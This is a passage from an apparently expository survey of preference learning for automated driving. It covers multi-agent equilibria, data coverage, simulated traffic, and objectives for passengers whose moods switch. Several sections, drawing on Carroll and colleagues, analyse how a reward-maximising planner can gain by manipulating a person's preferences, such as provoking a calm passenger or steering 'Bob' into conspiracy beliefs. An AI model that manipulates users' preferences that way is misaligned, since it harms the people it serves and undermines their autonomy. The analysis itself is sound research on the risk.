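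Adding features didn't reliably help either. Mo and colleagues repeated the experiment without the sickness feature, and again without the acceleration feature. Each smaller model produced the highest average emotion in four of the nine cases, and the full model in only one. Harder acceleration causes more sickness, so the two features overlap, and different sets of weights explain the comparisons about equally well. A measure of cut-ins could be just as hard to separate from clearance and braking, because a driver who cuts in usually leaves less room and forces the ego car to slow down.

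## What changes when the other agents have preferences of their own?

The methods so far learn one person's preferences and treat the merging driver as part of the scene. But the merging driver also has preferences and acts on them. If the ego car closes the gap, the result depends on whether the other driver would rather yield or push in. Predicting the result requires a reward function for each agent that scores what all the agents do together.

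### A merge with two deciding drivers

Suppose each car can go or yield. The ego car goes by closing the gap, and the merging car goes by moving into the lane. In the outcome (go, yield), the ego car goes and the merging car yields. The table gives invented rewards for the person in the ego car and for two possible merging drivers, one cautious and one bold.

| Ego car, merging car | Her reward | Cautious driver's reward | Bold driver's reward |
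|---|---|---|---|
| (go, yield) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| (yield, go) | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| (yield, yield) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (go, go) | −3 | −3 | 2 |

When both cars go, they nearly collide. The bold driver doesn't mind this and would rather squeeze in than wait.

A *Nash equilibrium* is an outcome in which no agent can gain by changing its own behaviour while the others keep theirs the same. Starting from (go, yield), if the ego car yielded instead, the outcome would be (yield, yield) and her reward would fall from 3 to 0. If the merging car went instead, the outcome would be (go, go). The cautious driver would lose 4 from that change and the bold driver would gain 1, so (go, yield) is an equilibrium only with the cautious driver.

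The outcome (yield, go) is an equilibrium with either driver. With the bold driver it is the only equilibrium, so a car that plans on (go, yield) will have a near miss.

Asking both drivers to compare (go, yield) with (yield, go) shows who wants priority. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first driver picks (go, yield) 88% of the time, and the other driver, whether cautious or bold, picks (yield, go) 88% of the time. The answers therefore don't show which kind of driver is merging. They also don't show whether (go, yield) is stable, because stability depends on what happens when only one car changes its action, and both actions differ between the two clips.

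The informative question for the merging driver compares (go, yield) with (go, go). The cautious driver picks (go, yield) 98% of the time, and the bold driver picks it 27% of the time. If both types are equally likely beforehand, one answer provides 0.47 bits of information about the driver's type. The matching question for the other driver compares (go, yield) with (yield, yield).

The computer could also work out the merging driver's answer indirectly, because differences in reward add up. The bold driver picks (yield, go) over (go, yield) 88% of the time and over (go, go) 73% of the time, which correspond to reward differences of 2 and 1. So the reward for (go, go) must be 1 higher than the reward for (go, yield). But this takes enough answers to estimate both rates well, and somebody still has to show the driver a clip in which both cars go.

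### What the data has to cover

A program that builds its own clips can include near misses at no risk, but recorded traffic contains few because drivers mostly avoid them. In *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked what a fixed set of recorded comparisons must contain for a computer to find an equilibrium. In their setting, every agent gives its own Bradley-Terry answer to each pair of trajectories. They measure how far a plan is from equilibrium by its *Nash gap*, the sum of the most each agent could gain by changing only its own behavior. The plan (go, yield) has a Nash gap of 0 with the cautious driver and 1 with the bold one.

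They distinguish three levels of coverage.

- *Single-policy coverage* means that the data are informative about the equilibrium itself, such as (go, yield).
- *Unilateral coverage* also includes every change that one agent could make alone, which adds (yield, yield) and (go, go).
- *Uniform coverage* includes everything the agents could do together, so it adds (yield, go) as well.

Zhang and colleagues prove that finding even an approximate equilibrium takes more than single-policy coverage, and that unilateral coverage is enough. Earlier work had shown that with one agent, data about the best policy are enough. The computer can then be pessimistic, treating anything the data barely cover as bad, and still identify the best policy. With two drivers, it also needs evidence that neither would gain by deviating. If every recorded merge ends in (go, yield), the recordings look the same whether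 the merging driver would lose 4 or gain 1 from (go, go).

Unilateral coverage is a much weaker requirement than uniform coverage when there are many agents. If ten cars can each go or yield, there are 1,024 joint outcomes, but unilateral coverage concerns only 11 of them, a given equilibrium and the ten outcomes in which one car changes its choice. The data need not contain all 11. The theory assumes that rewards are weighted sums of features, so comparisons of other manoeuvres can cover a missing outcome if they vary the same features. However, the algorithm in the proof is too slow to use.

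In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues therefore used a simpler method that learns rewards with a neural network and penalises behaviour that is rare in the data. They mixed trajectories from four kinds of team: all experts, experts with one rookie, all rookies, and agents acting at random. They simulated preferences using the agents' true scores. The table shows average scores for two of the four tasks: Reference, in which each of two agents knows only the other's target, and Overcooked, in which two agents work together in a kitchen.

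| Experts : one rookie : all rookies : random | Reference | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 : 1 | −18.9 | 238.9 |
| 2 : 1 : 0 : 1 | −18.8 | 221.8 |
| 3 : 0 : 0 : 1 | −18.8 | 35.3 |
| 4 : 0 : 0 : 0 | −29.0 | 3.4 |

In both tasks, the agents did badly when they learned only from experts. The comparison most relevant to the theorem is between the second and third rows, where trajectories with a single rookie replace some of the expert ones. This made a large difference in Overcooked and none in Reference. In a third task, the four datasets gave similar results. In a fourth, which required precise movements, the share of expert data mattered more than variety.

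The experiments are good evidence that a learner needs to see some bad behaviour, and weaker evidence that it needs to see one-agent changes in particular. They measured how well a team scored, but not whether any member could gain by deviating. The learning agents always shared a goal, so none of the tasks resembled a merge in which both drivers want to go first.

False answers are another problem, since a few of them can do a lot of damage if they concern a rare outcome. If 2% of the comparisons include (go, go) and somebody falsifies 5% of the dataset, the false answers could cover every comparison that shows whether (go, yield) is stable. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) gives an algorithm for corrupted data whose distance from equilibrium is at most of the order of

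nε + n/√m

where n is the number of agents, ε the corrupted share of the data and m the number of comparisons. Collecting four times as many comparisons halves the second term, but the first stays the same unless the data get cleaner. This bound requires uniform coverage, which is rarely available in practice, so the work goes on to treat unilateral coverage as well.

### One answer for the team or one for each agent

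Many multi-agent methods assume that all the agents share one reward, so a person can compare the behaviour of a whole team with a single answer. A shared reward removes the conflict between drivers. The best joint plan is then an equilibrium, because any deviation that benefited one agent would benefit the whole team, and no such deviation exists if the plan is already the best.

The usual approach has two stages: learn the team's reward from comparisons, then train the agents to maximise it. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025), in *O-MAPL*, combine the two. Their method learns a function Q(s, a), the total reward the team can expect if it takes the joint action a in state s and acts well afterwards. If V(s′) is the value of the next state, the reward for a single step is

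r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)]

where γ is a discount on later rewards and E is the average over possible next states. The reward is what remains when the value of everything that comes later is taken away. Bui and colleagues put the right-hand side into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the reward, so the comparisons train Q directly. They build Q as a weighted sum of one function per agent. Each agent then learns to imitate actions in the data, giving more weight to those that Q rates highly for the team, and can afterwards act on its own observations.

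The tests of the method covered 19 battles from the strategy game StarCraft II and three simulated robots. Each battle had 2,000 sampled pairs of trajectories, and a rule labeled the trajectory from the better dataset as preferred. Teams trained with the method won an average of 35% of the time across the battles, compared with 24% for a two-stage method. A version that learned Q but gave every agent's function equal weight won 32%, which suggests that most of the advantage came from skipping the separate reward model. When the language model GPT-4o labeled the pairs instead of the rule, the full method's average rose to 38%.

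No people answered any of the questions, and Bui and colleagues note that no human-labelled preference datasets existed for such tasks. They also limit the method to cooperative agents. In the merge, there may be no team preference to learn, because one driver prefers (go, yield) and the other prefers (yield, go). An observer who picks one of these outcomes is deciding whose wishes count for more.

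*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each agent its own teacher. In the paper's simplest procedure, one agent tries a new policy while the others keep theirs, and it adopts the new policy if its teacher prefers the results to those of the old one. The procedure stops when no teacher approves any further change. The same one-agent comparisons show whether a merge is stable.

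If the procedure starts from (go, yield) with the bold driver, the merging car switches to going. The ego car then switches to yielding, and the procedure stops at (yield, go), the equilibrium. In some games, though, the procedure never stops. For example, if one driver wants to be in the same lane as a second driver, who wants to avoid the first, they will keep changing lanes.

Mu and colleagues assume that a teacher prefers a change exactly when it improves the team's true reward. Every accepted change then makes the team better off, so the procedure cannot cycle. The assumption is reasonable for a factory line, but it fails on the motorway, where the bold driver gains 1 by pushing in and the other driver loses 6.

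Their practical method learns a reward function from each teacher's answers and trains the agents to maximise the sum. This creates another difficulty when interests conflict, because the size of a learned reward also depends on how consistently the teacher answers. With the cautious driver, (go, yield) and (yield, go) both have a total reward of 4. If she ranked the outcomes the same way but answered less consistently, her learned rewards could be half as large. The totals would then be 2.5 and 3.5, and the computer would give the other driver priority for answering more consistently.

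The experiments used simple rules to simulate the teachers, and the agents cooperated on three small coordination tasks and a simulated phone production line. The method did about as well as a standard algorithm that knew the true reward, although it learned slightly more slowly on one task. It also did better than methods that learn a single team reward, but those methods were at a disadvantage because they were given a random answer whenever the agents' preferences conflicted, to imitate an overloaded human judge.

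### What the order of preferences can determine

These methods rely on the size of reward differences. If people's mistakes don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, only the order of their preferences may be reliable. *Learning in Continuous Games from Pairwise Preference Feedback* (Barakat, 2026) examines what can be learned from that order alone. Each player compares two of its own actions while the other players' actions stay fixed. The answer may be wrong, but the chance of a mistake doesn't depend on how much better one action is than the other.

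These answers determine each player's best response to the others, and therefore every *pure* Nash equilibrium, in which each player commits to a single action. In the two-car game, four accurate comparisons are enough to find these equilibria. Each driver chooses between going and yielding, once with the other car going and once with it yielding.

Other standard concepts depend on the size of the differences in reward. In a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a signal, such as a traffic light, recommends a joint outcome at random, and no player would do better on average by committing in advance to one fixed action. Suppose the signal recommends (go, yield), (yield, go) and (yield, yield) equally often, and the merging driver is cautious. Her average reward is (3 + 1 + 0)/3 = 1.33. If she always went, the other car would yield two-thirds of the time, and she would average (3 + 3 − 3)/3 = 1.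 She should follow the signal, and so should the other driver.

Now suppose that both drivers rate a near miss at −1 instead of −3. Both still give the same answers to all the one-car questions. But always going now earns a driver 1.67 on average, so the arrangement is no longer a coarse correlated equilibrium. Barakat proves that the only coarse correlated equilibria that remain equilibria after every change of this kind are those that always recommend a pure Nash equilibrium, such as a signal that alternates between (go, yield) and (yield, go).

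The same problem affects *external regret*, a common measure of how well a player is learning. It compares the player's total reward with what they would have earned by always playing the single action that was best in hindsight. Barakat shows that the same sequence of play can have no regret in one game and steadily growing regret in another, even though the players would answer every comparison the same way in both games.

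Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person's repeated answers can show whether she values a near miss at −3 or −1. When the merging car goes, she picks yielding over going 98% of the time if the value is −3 and 88% of the time if it is −1.

Barakat also proposes a learning rule that needs only the order of each player's preferences. For example, a driver choosing a speed compares driving slightly faster with driving slightly slower, given the other car's current speed. She then moves towards the one she prefers, by a step whose size doesn't depend on how strongly she prefers it. Each player makes one comparison per round. Under some technical conditions, the players' actions converge to the set of Nash equilibria in *ordinal potential games*, where a single hidden function ranks each player's options just as that player does. The work is theoretical and doesn't test the rule with people.

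In a merge with the cautious driver, one-car comparisons show that (go, yield) and (yield, go) are both stable, but not which of the two either driver prefers. The question about priority reveals that preference, so a designer who wants to choose between equilibria has to ask both kinds of question.

### Ranking simulated traffic

A merge on a real road may involve dozens of other vehicles and pedestrians. *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models Using Implicit Feedback* (Tian and Goel, 2025) applies preference learning to scenes with up to 128 such agents. Its model, developed at the self-driving company Waymo and the University of California, Berkeley, takes one second of traffic as input and generates the next eight seconds for everyone in the scene.

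Ranking scenes with many agents takes people a long time. In a small study by Tian and Goel with five participants, ranking a pair took an average of 0.7 seconds with one agent in the scene and 42 seconds with 80. They estimated that labelling their whole dataset would take one person 633 days.

The preferences came from recorded driving. For each recorded scene, the model generated 64 possible continuations, and a formula measured how far each one was from what really happened. The 16 closest became the preferred examples and the 16 farthest the unpreferred ones. Further training then made the preferred continuations more likely relative to the others.

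"Preferred" therefore means closer to the recording. This is a sensible goal for a simulator, including one that supplies reactive agents for comparison questions, because simulated drivers should be as rude or polite as real ones. But closeness to the recording doesn't measure what a passenger would like, or even which of the 64 continuations the recorded drivers would have chosen. The recording also shows only one of the things people might have done, so if it shows (go, yield), a smooth merge in which the ego car yields counts as worse, though it may be just as realistic.

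The distance formula treats each agent separately. It describes the agent at every time step by five features: whether it has collided, its distance from the edge of the road, its clearance to other road users, how hard it is accelerating or braking, and its speed. It then matches the agent's simulated time steps to its recorded ones so that the total difference between them is as small as possible, and adds up these totals for all the agents.

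Such a sum can miss how one driver responds to another. Suppose the recording shows (go, yield), and each car's distance is 0 if it acts as it did in the recording and 1 otherwise. Then (yield, yield), in which both cars hesitate, has a total distance of 1, while (yield, go), a smooth merge, has a total of 2. The formula would rank the hesitation above the smooth merge, even though the drivers respond to each other only in the merge. Clearance and collisions depend on both cars, and the formula gives collisions the most weight, so it would usually detect a crash. It is less likely to detect a missing response that leaves the cars an ordinary distance apart.

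The formula also ignores the order of the time steps, which distinguishes a response from a coincidence. Braking a second before another car cuts in can look the same as braking a second after, unless the clearance differs.

The results fit this concern. On a standard benchmark, the overall realism score rose from 0.721 to 0.739. The component for keeping to the road layout rose from 0.815 to 0.867, but the interaction component rose only from 0.778 to 0.786. When Tian and Goel ranked continuations by collisions alone, the interaction score was 0.788, so the other four features did not improve it. A distance that compared pairs of cars, for example by the delay between one car's move and the other's braking, would test more directly whether simulated drivers respond to each other as real ones do.

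## What should a robot do with a preference that can switch?

Even a car that has learned a person's reward dynamics perfectly needs an objective to plan with. Basu and colleagues planned a separate trajectory for each mode, but they proposed no objective for a drive in which the mode changes. The car could maximise the reward of her current mode, the expected reward over her possible modes, or the total reward over the whole drive. It could also follow the preference she has when calm, or the one she would endorse on reflection. Designers can combine any of these with fixed legal and safety limits.

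### Acting on her present mood

The case for following the passenger's current mode is that she is the one in the car, and overriding what somebody wants now requires a good reason. Her mood may also be informative, since she may be right to want something different when another driver has just swerved at her.

The main objection is that the consequences of serving a mood may outlast it. If the car closes the gap while she is angry, she could regret it for the rest of the trip. Serving a mood may also strengthen it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews psychological research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, most often when their initial preference was weak. If the car retaliates whenever she is irritated, a passing impulse could become a lasting preference, although having the car choose for her may not have the same effect as choosing for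 herself.

The car also has to guess her mode, which is a reason to maximise expected reward rather than act on the likelier mode. After a cut-in, the competitive mode has a probability of 0.88 in the motorway model. Closing the gap then has an expected reward of 0.88 × 5.26 + 0.12 × 3.06 = 5.00, and yielding has 3.32, so the car closes the gap under either rule. The rules can lead to different choices when the car is less sure and a mistake loses more reward in one mode than in the other. Say the competitive mode is 60% likely, and the wrong manoeuvre reduces her reward by 2.2 if she is calm but only 1.1 if she is competitive. A car that acts on the likelier mode closes the gap, with an expected loss of 0.4 × 2.2 = 0.88. Yielding has an expected loss of 0.6 × 1.1 = 0.66, so a car that maximises expected reward yields.

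This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty only if a loss of 2.2 in one mode is twice as bad for her as a loss of 1.1 in the other.

### When the car's own driving changes her mood

A car that maximises the total reward over a drive can avoid a sharp manoeuvre that would save two seconds but leave its user irritated for the next ten minutes. To do this, it has to predict how its driving affects her mood, and it can then also increase the total reward by changing her mood in ways she would not want.

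In the 2019 model, the ego car's driving helps determine her next mode. In the motorway example, her probability of being calm is 0.92 after her car yields and 0.08 after it closes the gap. That difference is larger than the one between a polite merge and a cut-in.

Suppose the car's next manoeuvre determines her mode for the two merges after it. Over those merges, a plan that keeps her calm scores 10 under her calm weights, while a plan that provokes her competitive mode scores 12 under her competitive weights. A planner that maximises the total score will provoke her, even if she would have objected beforehand. Halving the competitive weights doesn't change how she ranks any pair of clips in either mode, but it lowers the provoking plan's score to 6, so the planner keeps her calm.

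Comparisons within each mode can't show which scale is right. Halving the competitive weights lowers the predicted chance that she picks the gap-closing clip in that mode from 90% to 75%. But this chance measures how consistently she answers, and an angry person may answer very consistently about something that matters little to her. The limit on the length of each mode's weights also affects the scale.

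The absolute level of the rewards causes a similar problem. Subtracting 2 from the score of every clip in the competitive mode changes none of her answers, but over two merges it lowers the provoking plan's total score from 12 to 8. Such a constant is harmless with one fixed reward, but when the car can influence her mode, the constant can affect which mode the car brings about.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example. In her ordinary state, a person gives a machine 5 points for doing nothing and 0 for influencing her. In the influenced state, she gives it 25 for doing nothing and 20 for influencing her. She prefers inaction in both states, by the same margin. But influencing her keeps her in the state with the higher scores, so a planner that adds up the scores influences her at every step except the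 last. The scores in the influenced state are the ordinary ones plus 20, so her comparisons would be the same in both states. The planner would influence her only because of the added 20, which her comparisons cannot determine.

Treating a cut-in as a feature of a fixed reward, instead of a cause of moods, doesn't avoid the difficulty. A separate term for the cut-in drops out of every comparison, but it matters when the planner's following distance affects how often other drivers cut in. Carroll and colleagues argue more generally that if a designer combines a person's states into one context-dependent reward, either the designer has implicitly chosen to add up her momentary scores, or it is still undecided whose scores to use.

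### Eight notions of alignment

To study that question, they extend the Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions. It has states, actions, rules for how actions change the state, and a reward. Their *dynamic reward* version adds a cognitive state θ, which is anything about the person that affects her evaluations, such as her preferences, beliefs or emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the machine's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. In the motorway example, θ is her mode.

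Each reward function can evaluate any moment, including those when she is in another state. So while she is calm, she can have a view about how the car should drive when she is angry. Carroll and colleagues call the situation *normatively ambiguous* if no single plan is best according to every reward function she could come to have.

In the main example, a system can expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories. At first he scores exposure at −100 and inaction at 10. Once exposure has made him a conspiracy theorist, he scores further exposure at 100 and inaction at −100. If the system adds up the scores he gives at each step, the first exposure subtracts 100 and each later one adds 100, so repeated exposure scores higher than inaction over any period of three steps or more.

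The same numbers could also describe an automated personal trainer. A tired woman on a couch doesn't want it to nudge her to exercise, but she is glad of the nudges once she is energised. Many people would object to what happens to Bob and approve of the trainer, although the two problems are mathematically identical. Calming an angry passenger is like the trainer's nudging and provoking a calm one is like what happens to Bob, but a formula that uses only the scores can't distinguish them.

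Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, or notions of alignment.

| Objective | Preferences that judge each moment | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she has at that moment | Rewards moving her into states with higher scores |
| Final reward | Those she has at the end | Ignores her earlier objections to influence |
| Initial reward | Those she has at the start | Can lock her in, or lead her to a life she comes to hate |
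| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the machine | Gives up on helping her improve on that course, and can still influence her |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has at that moment, with no change to their natural course | May allow little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | Those she has now, one step ahead | Misses later costs, and some influence pays off at once |
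| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it, and it can still lead to unwanted influence |
| ParetoUD | All those she could have; none may rate the plan below inaction | Often allows only inaction |

The failure of initial reward is the least obvious, because a machine that ignores changes in a person's preferences seems to have no reason to cause them. In the paper's counterexample, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate being one. A machine that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however unhappy he becomes.

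Maximising the total over a drive corresponds to real-time reward. Carroll and colleagues prove that, over a long enough period, this leads the robot to influence the person if the person's preference can switch only once, outcomes are predictable, and the average reward available after the switch is higher than the best available without it. The theorem doesn't cover a passenger's moods, which are reversible and uncertain, but a reversible state can still create the same incentive, as Bob's does.

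If the car plans only one manoeuvre ahead, as in myopic reward, it gains nothing by provoking her now to collect higher scores later. But it also misses delayed effects. A burst of acceleration might please her for a moment and leave her on edge for miles. Asking her to rate each drive afterwards would bring the car closer to final reward, but the car could then learn to leave her in whatever mood produces generous ratings.

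ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguously desirable") needs no common scale, because it compares each plan only with inaction, separately under each reward function. Among the plans that qualify, it also rules out any that another plan beats on one reward function without losing on the rest. But on a motorway, no manoeuvre counts as inaction. If the baseline is yielding, closing the gap fails the test because it lowers the calm score from 5.26 to 3.06. Yielding fails if the baseline is closing the gap, because it lowers the competitive score by the same amount. Only a manoeuvre that she prefers in both modes, perhaps a lane change, passes whatever the baseline. The choice of baseline therefore decides the most important case, where the two modes disagree.

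Someone who favours real-time reward could reply that if Bob's scores are right, he is better off as a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues answer that this assumes his scores can be compared between states. If each version of Bob could revise his scores to outweigh the other's, the scores would grow without end. This answer shows convincingly that nobody has justified the comparison, but it doesn't show that a comparison is impossible.

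The objections to the eight objectives rest on small invented examples and on judgements about which outcomes are bad, and the researchers accept that readers may dispute those judgements. The examples show that each objective can go wrong, but not how often it would in a real car. In the examples, the machine already knows every reward function and how it changes, whereas a real car is far from knowing this about drivers.

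### The preference she has when calm

Following the calm preference throughout is a form of privileged reward. One advantage is that a person can tell her car before setting off to let people in however annoyed she gets, and the car can keep to that instruction more reliably than she could. This approach also removes the direct gain from provoking her, because the competitive mode's scores no longer count.

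A calm person may be wrong about what she will need. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman who asks an assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order some. If the assistant refuses, it follows her earlier instruction but overrules her current one. A car that follows a passenger's calm preferences while she is irritated also overrules her, and she may be irritated for a good reason.

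A person's calm preferences can also differ from her reflective ones. In the economists' money games, people decided in advance to withdraw help from players who had behaved selfishly, so a person could calmly endorse closing the gap on a rude driver. She might also have calm habits that she would reject on reflection. A researcher could show her the two manoeuvres after the drive, explain what each did to the other driver, and ask which rule she wants the car to follow in future. Ideally, the researcher would ask again on another day, after she has been in both moods.

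Carroll and colleagues relate their notion of unambiguous desirability to a test by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, under which a nudge is acceptable if the person agrees both before and after it that it is beneficial. That seems a good test for deliberate attempts to calm her down. Under it, the car could leave more room if she welcomes this in both moods, but it could not provoke her to get higher scores. The test doesn't settle how the car should ordinarily drive when her preferences about that differ between moods.

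Kanwal and Tran go further and treat alignment as governing how machines affect preferences over time. They want people's values to develop coherently and in ways people endorse on reflection, with limits on manipulation. They also distinguish layers of preference, from short-term wants to practical goals, identity and abstract values. These layers fit the motorway example, where a wish to keep a rude driver out can coexist with a wish to be considerate. But distinguishing the layers doesn't settle which wish should prevail in a given merge, and a car that always favoured the deeper layer would never let her act on an impulse.

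### Limits, and the people outside the car

Fixed limits avoid some of these problems. If the car may not exceed a certain speed or leave less than a certain clearance, rescaling her weights can't change that. Limits are also easier to test than a claim about what she would endorse, and they guard against answers like that of the simulator participant who preferred hitting another car to leaving the road. But they don't settle the original choice between yielding and closing the gap when both are legal and safe. A rigid limit can also be wrong in an emergency, as when the car has to cross a lane marking to avoid a crash.

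The choice also affects other people, because other drivers react to her car's response. Suppose two cars meet repeatedly, and in each round each car copies the other's last mode with probability 0.88 and otherwise does the opposite. One car starts competitive and the other calm. Exactly one will be competitive in the next round if both copy or neither does, which has probability 0.88² + 0.12² = 0.79. Nearly always, this means they have swapped roles and the second car is retaliating. The pattern of one competitive car and one calm car ends in any given round with probability 2 × 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.21, so it lasts about 4.7 rounds on average.

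After one car acts competitively, the two cars are equally likely to both become calm or both become competitive. If both become competitive, the competition lasts another 4.4 rounds on average. The single competitive act leads to about 3.2 further competitive acts, compared with two cars that both start calm, and the other car commits more than half of them.

If one of the cars always stays calm, the other follows a competitive act with a calm one 88% of the time, and the episode lasts only 1.1 rounds on average. This is a strong argument for limiting retaliation, but the probabilities are invented, and two strangers on a motorway rarely meet five times. They may pass their irritation on to other drivers instead. The calculation also assumes that people won't adapt. If drivers learn that automated cars always give way, they may cut in on them more often, and the passengers will be worse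 off.

In the 2019 user study, people judged the driving only as passengers, not as the driver of the merging car. If yielding leaves the passenger 2 units worse off and the merging driver 4 units better off, closing the gap gives the passenger what she wants but harms the other driver more than it helps her. Adding the two numbers requires a common scale between people, which is at least as hard to justify as a common scale between the passenger's moods. Using the weight she gives the other driver doesn't solve this, because that weight is zero if she is egoistic.

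Her wish should still count for something. People may lawfully drive assertively, doing so may delay the other driver by only a second, and a passenger who dislikes how her car drives may take over and drive worse. But although she chose to travel in this car, the people around it have not agreed to bear the risks of her moods. It therefore seems reasonable to let her preferences decide matters that mainly affect her, such as how briskly the car accelerates on an empty road, and to give them much less weight in deciding whether it forces another driver to brake. Applying that rule requires judging which effects on others are acceptable, but not measuring her satisfaction against theirs.

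Comparisons could inform that judgement. Researchers could show people the same two clips from the merging car's point of view, once after a polite merge and once after a cut-in, and ask which clip they prefer each time. The answers would show whether people in the merging car's position object to the ego car closing the gap, and whether they think a driver who has cut in deserves it.
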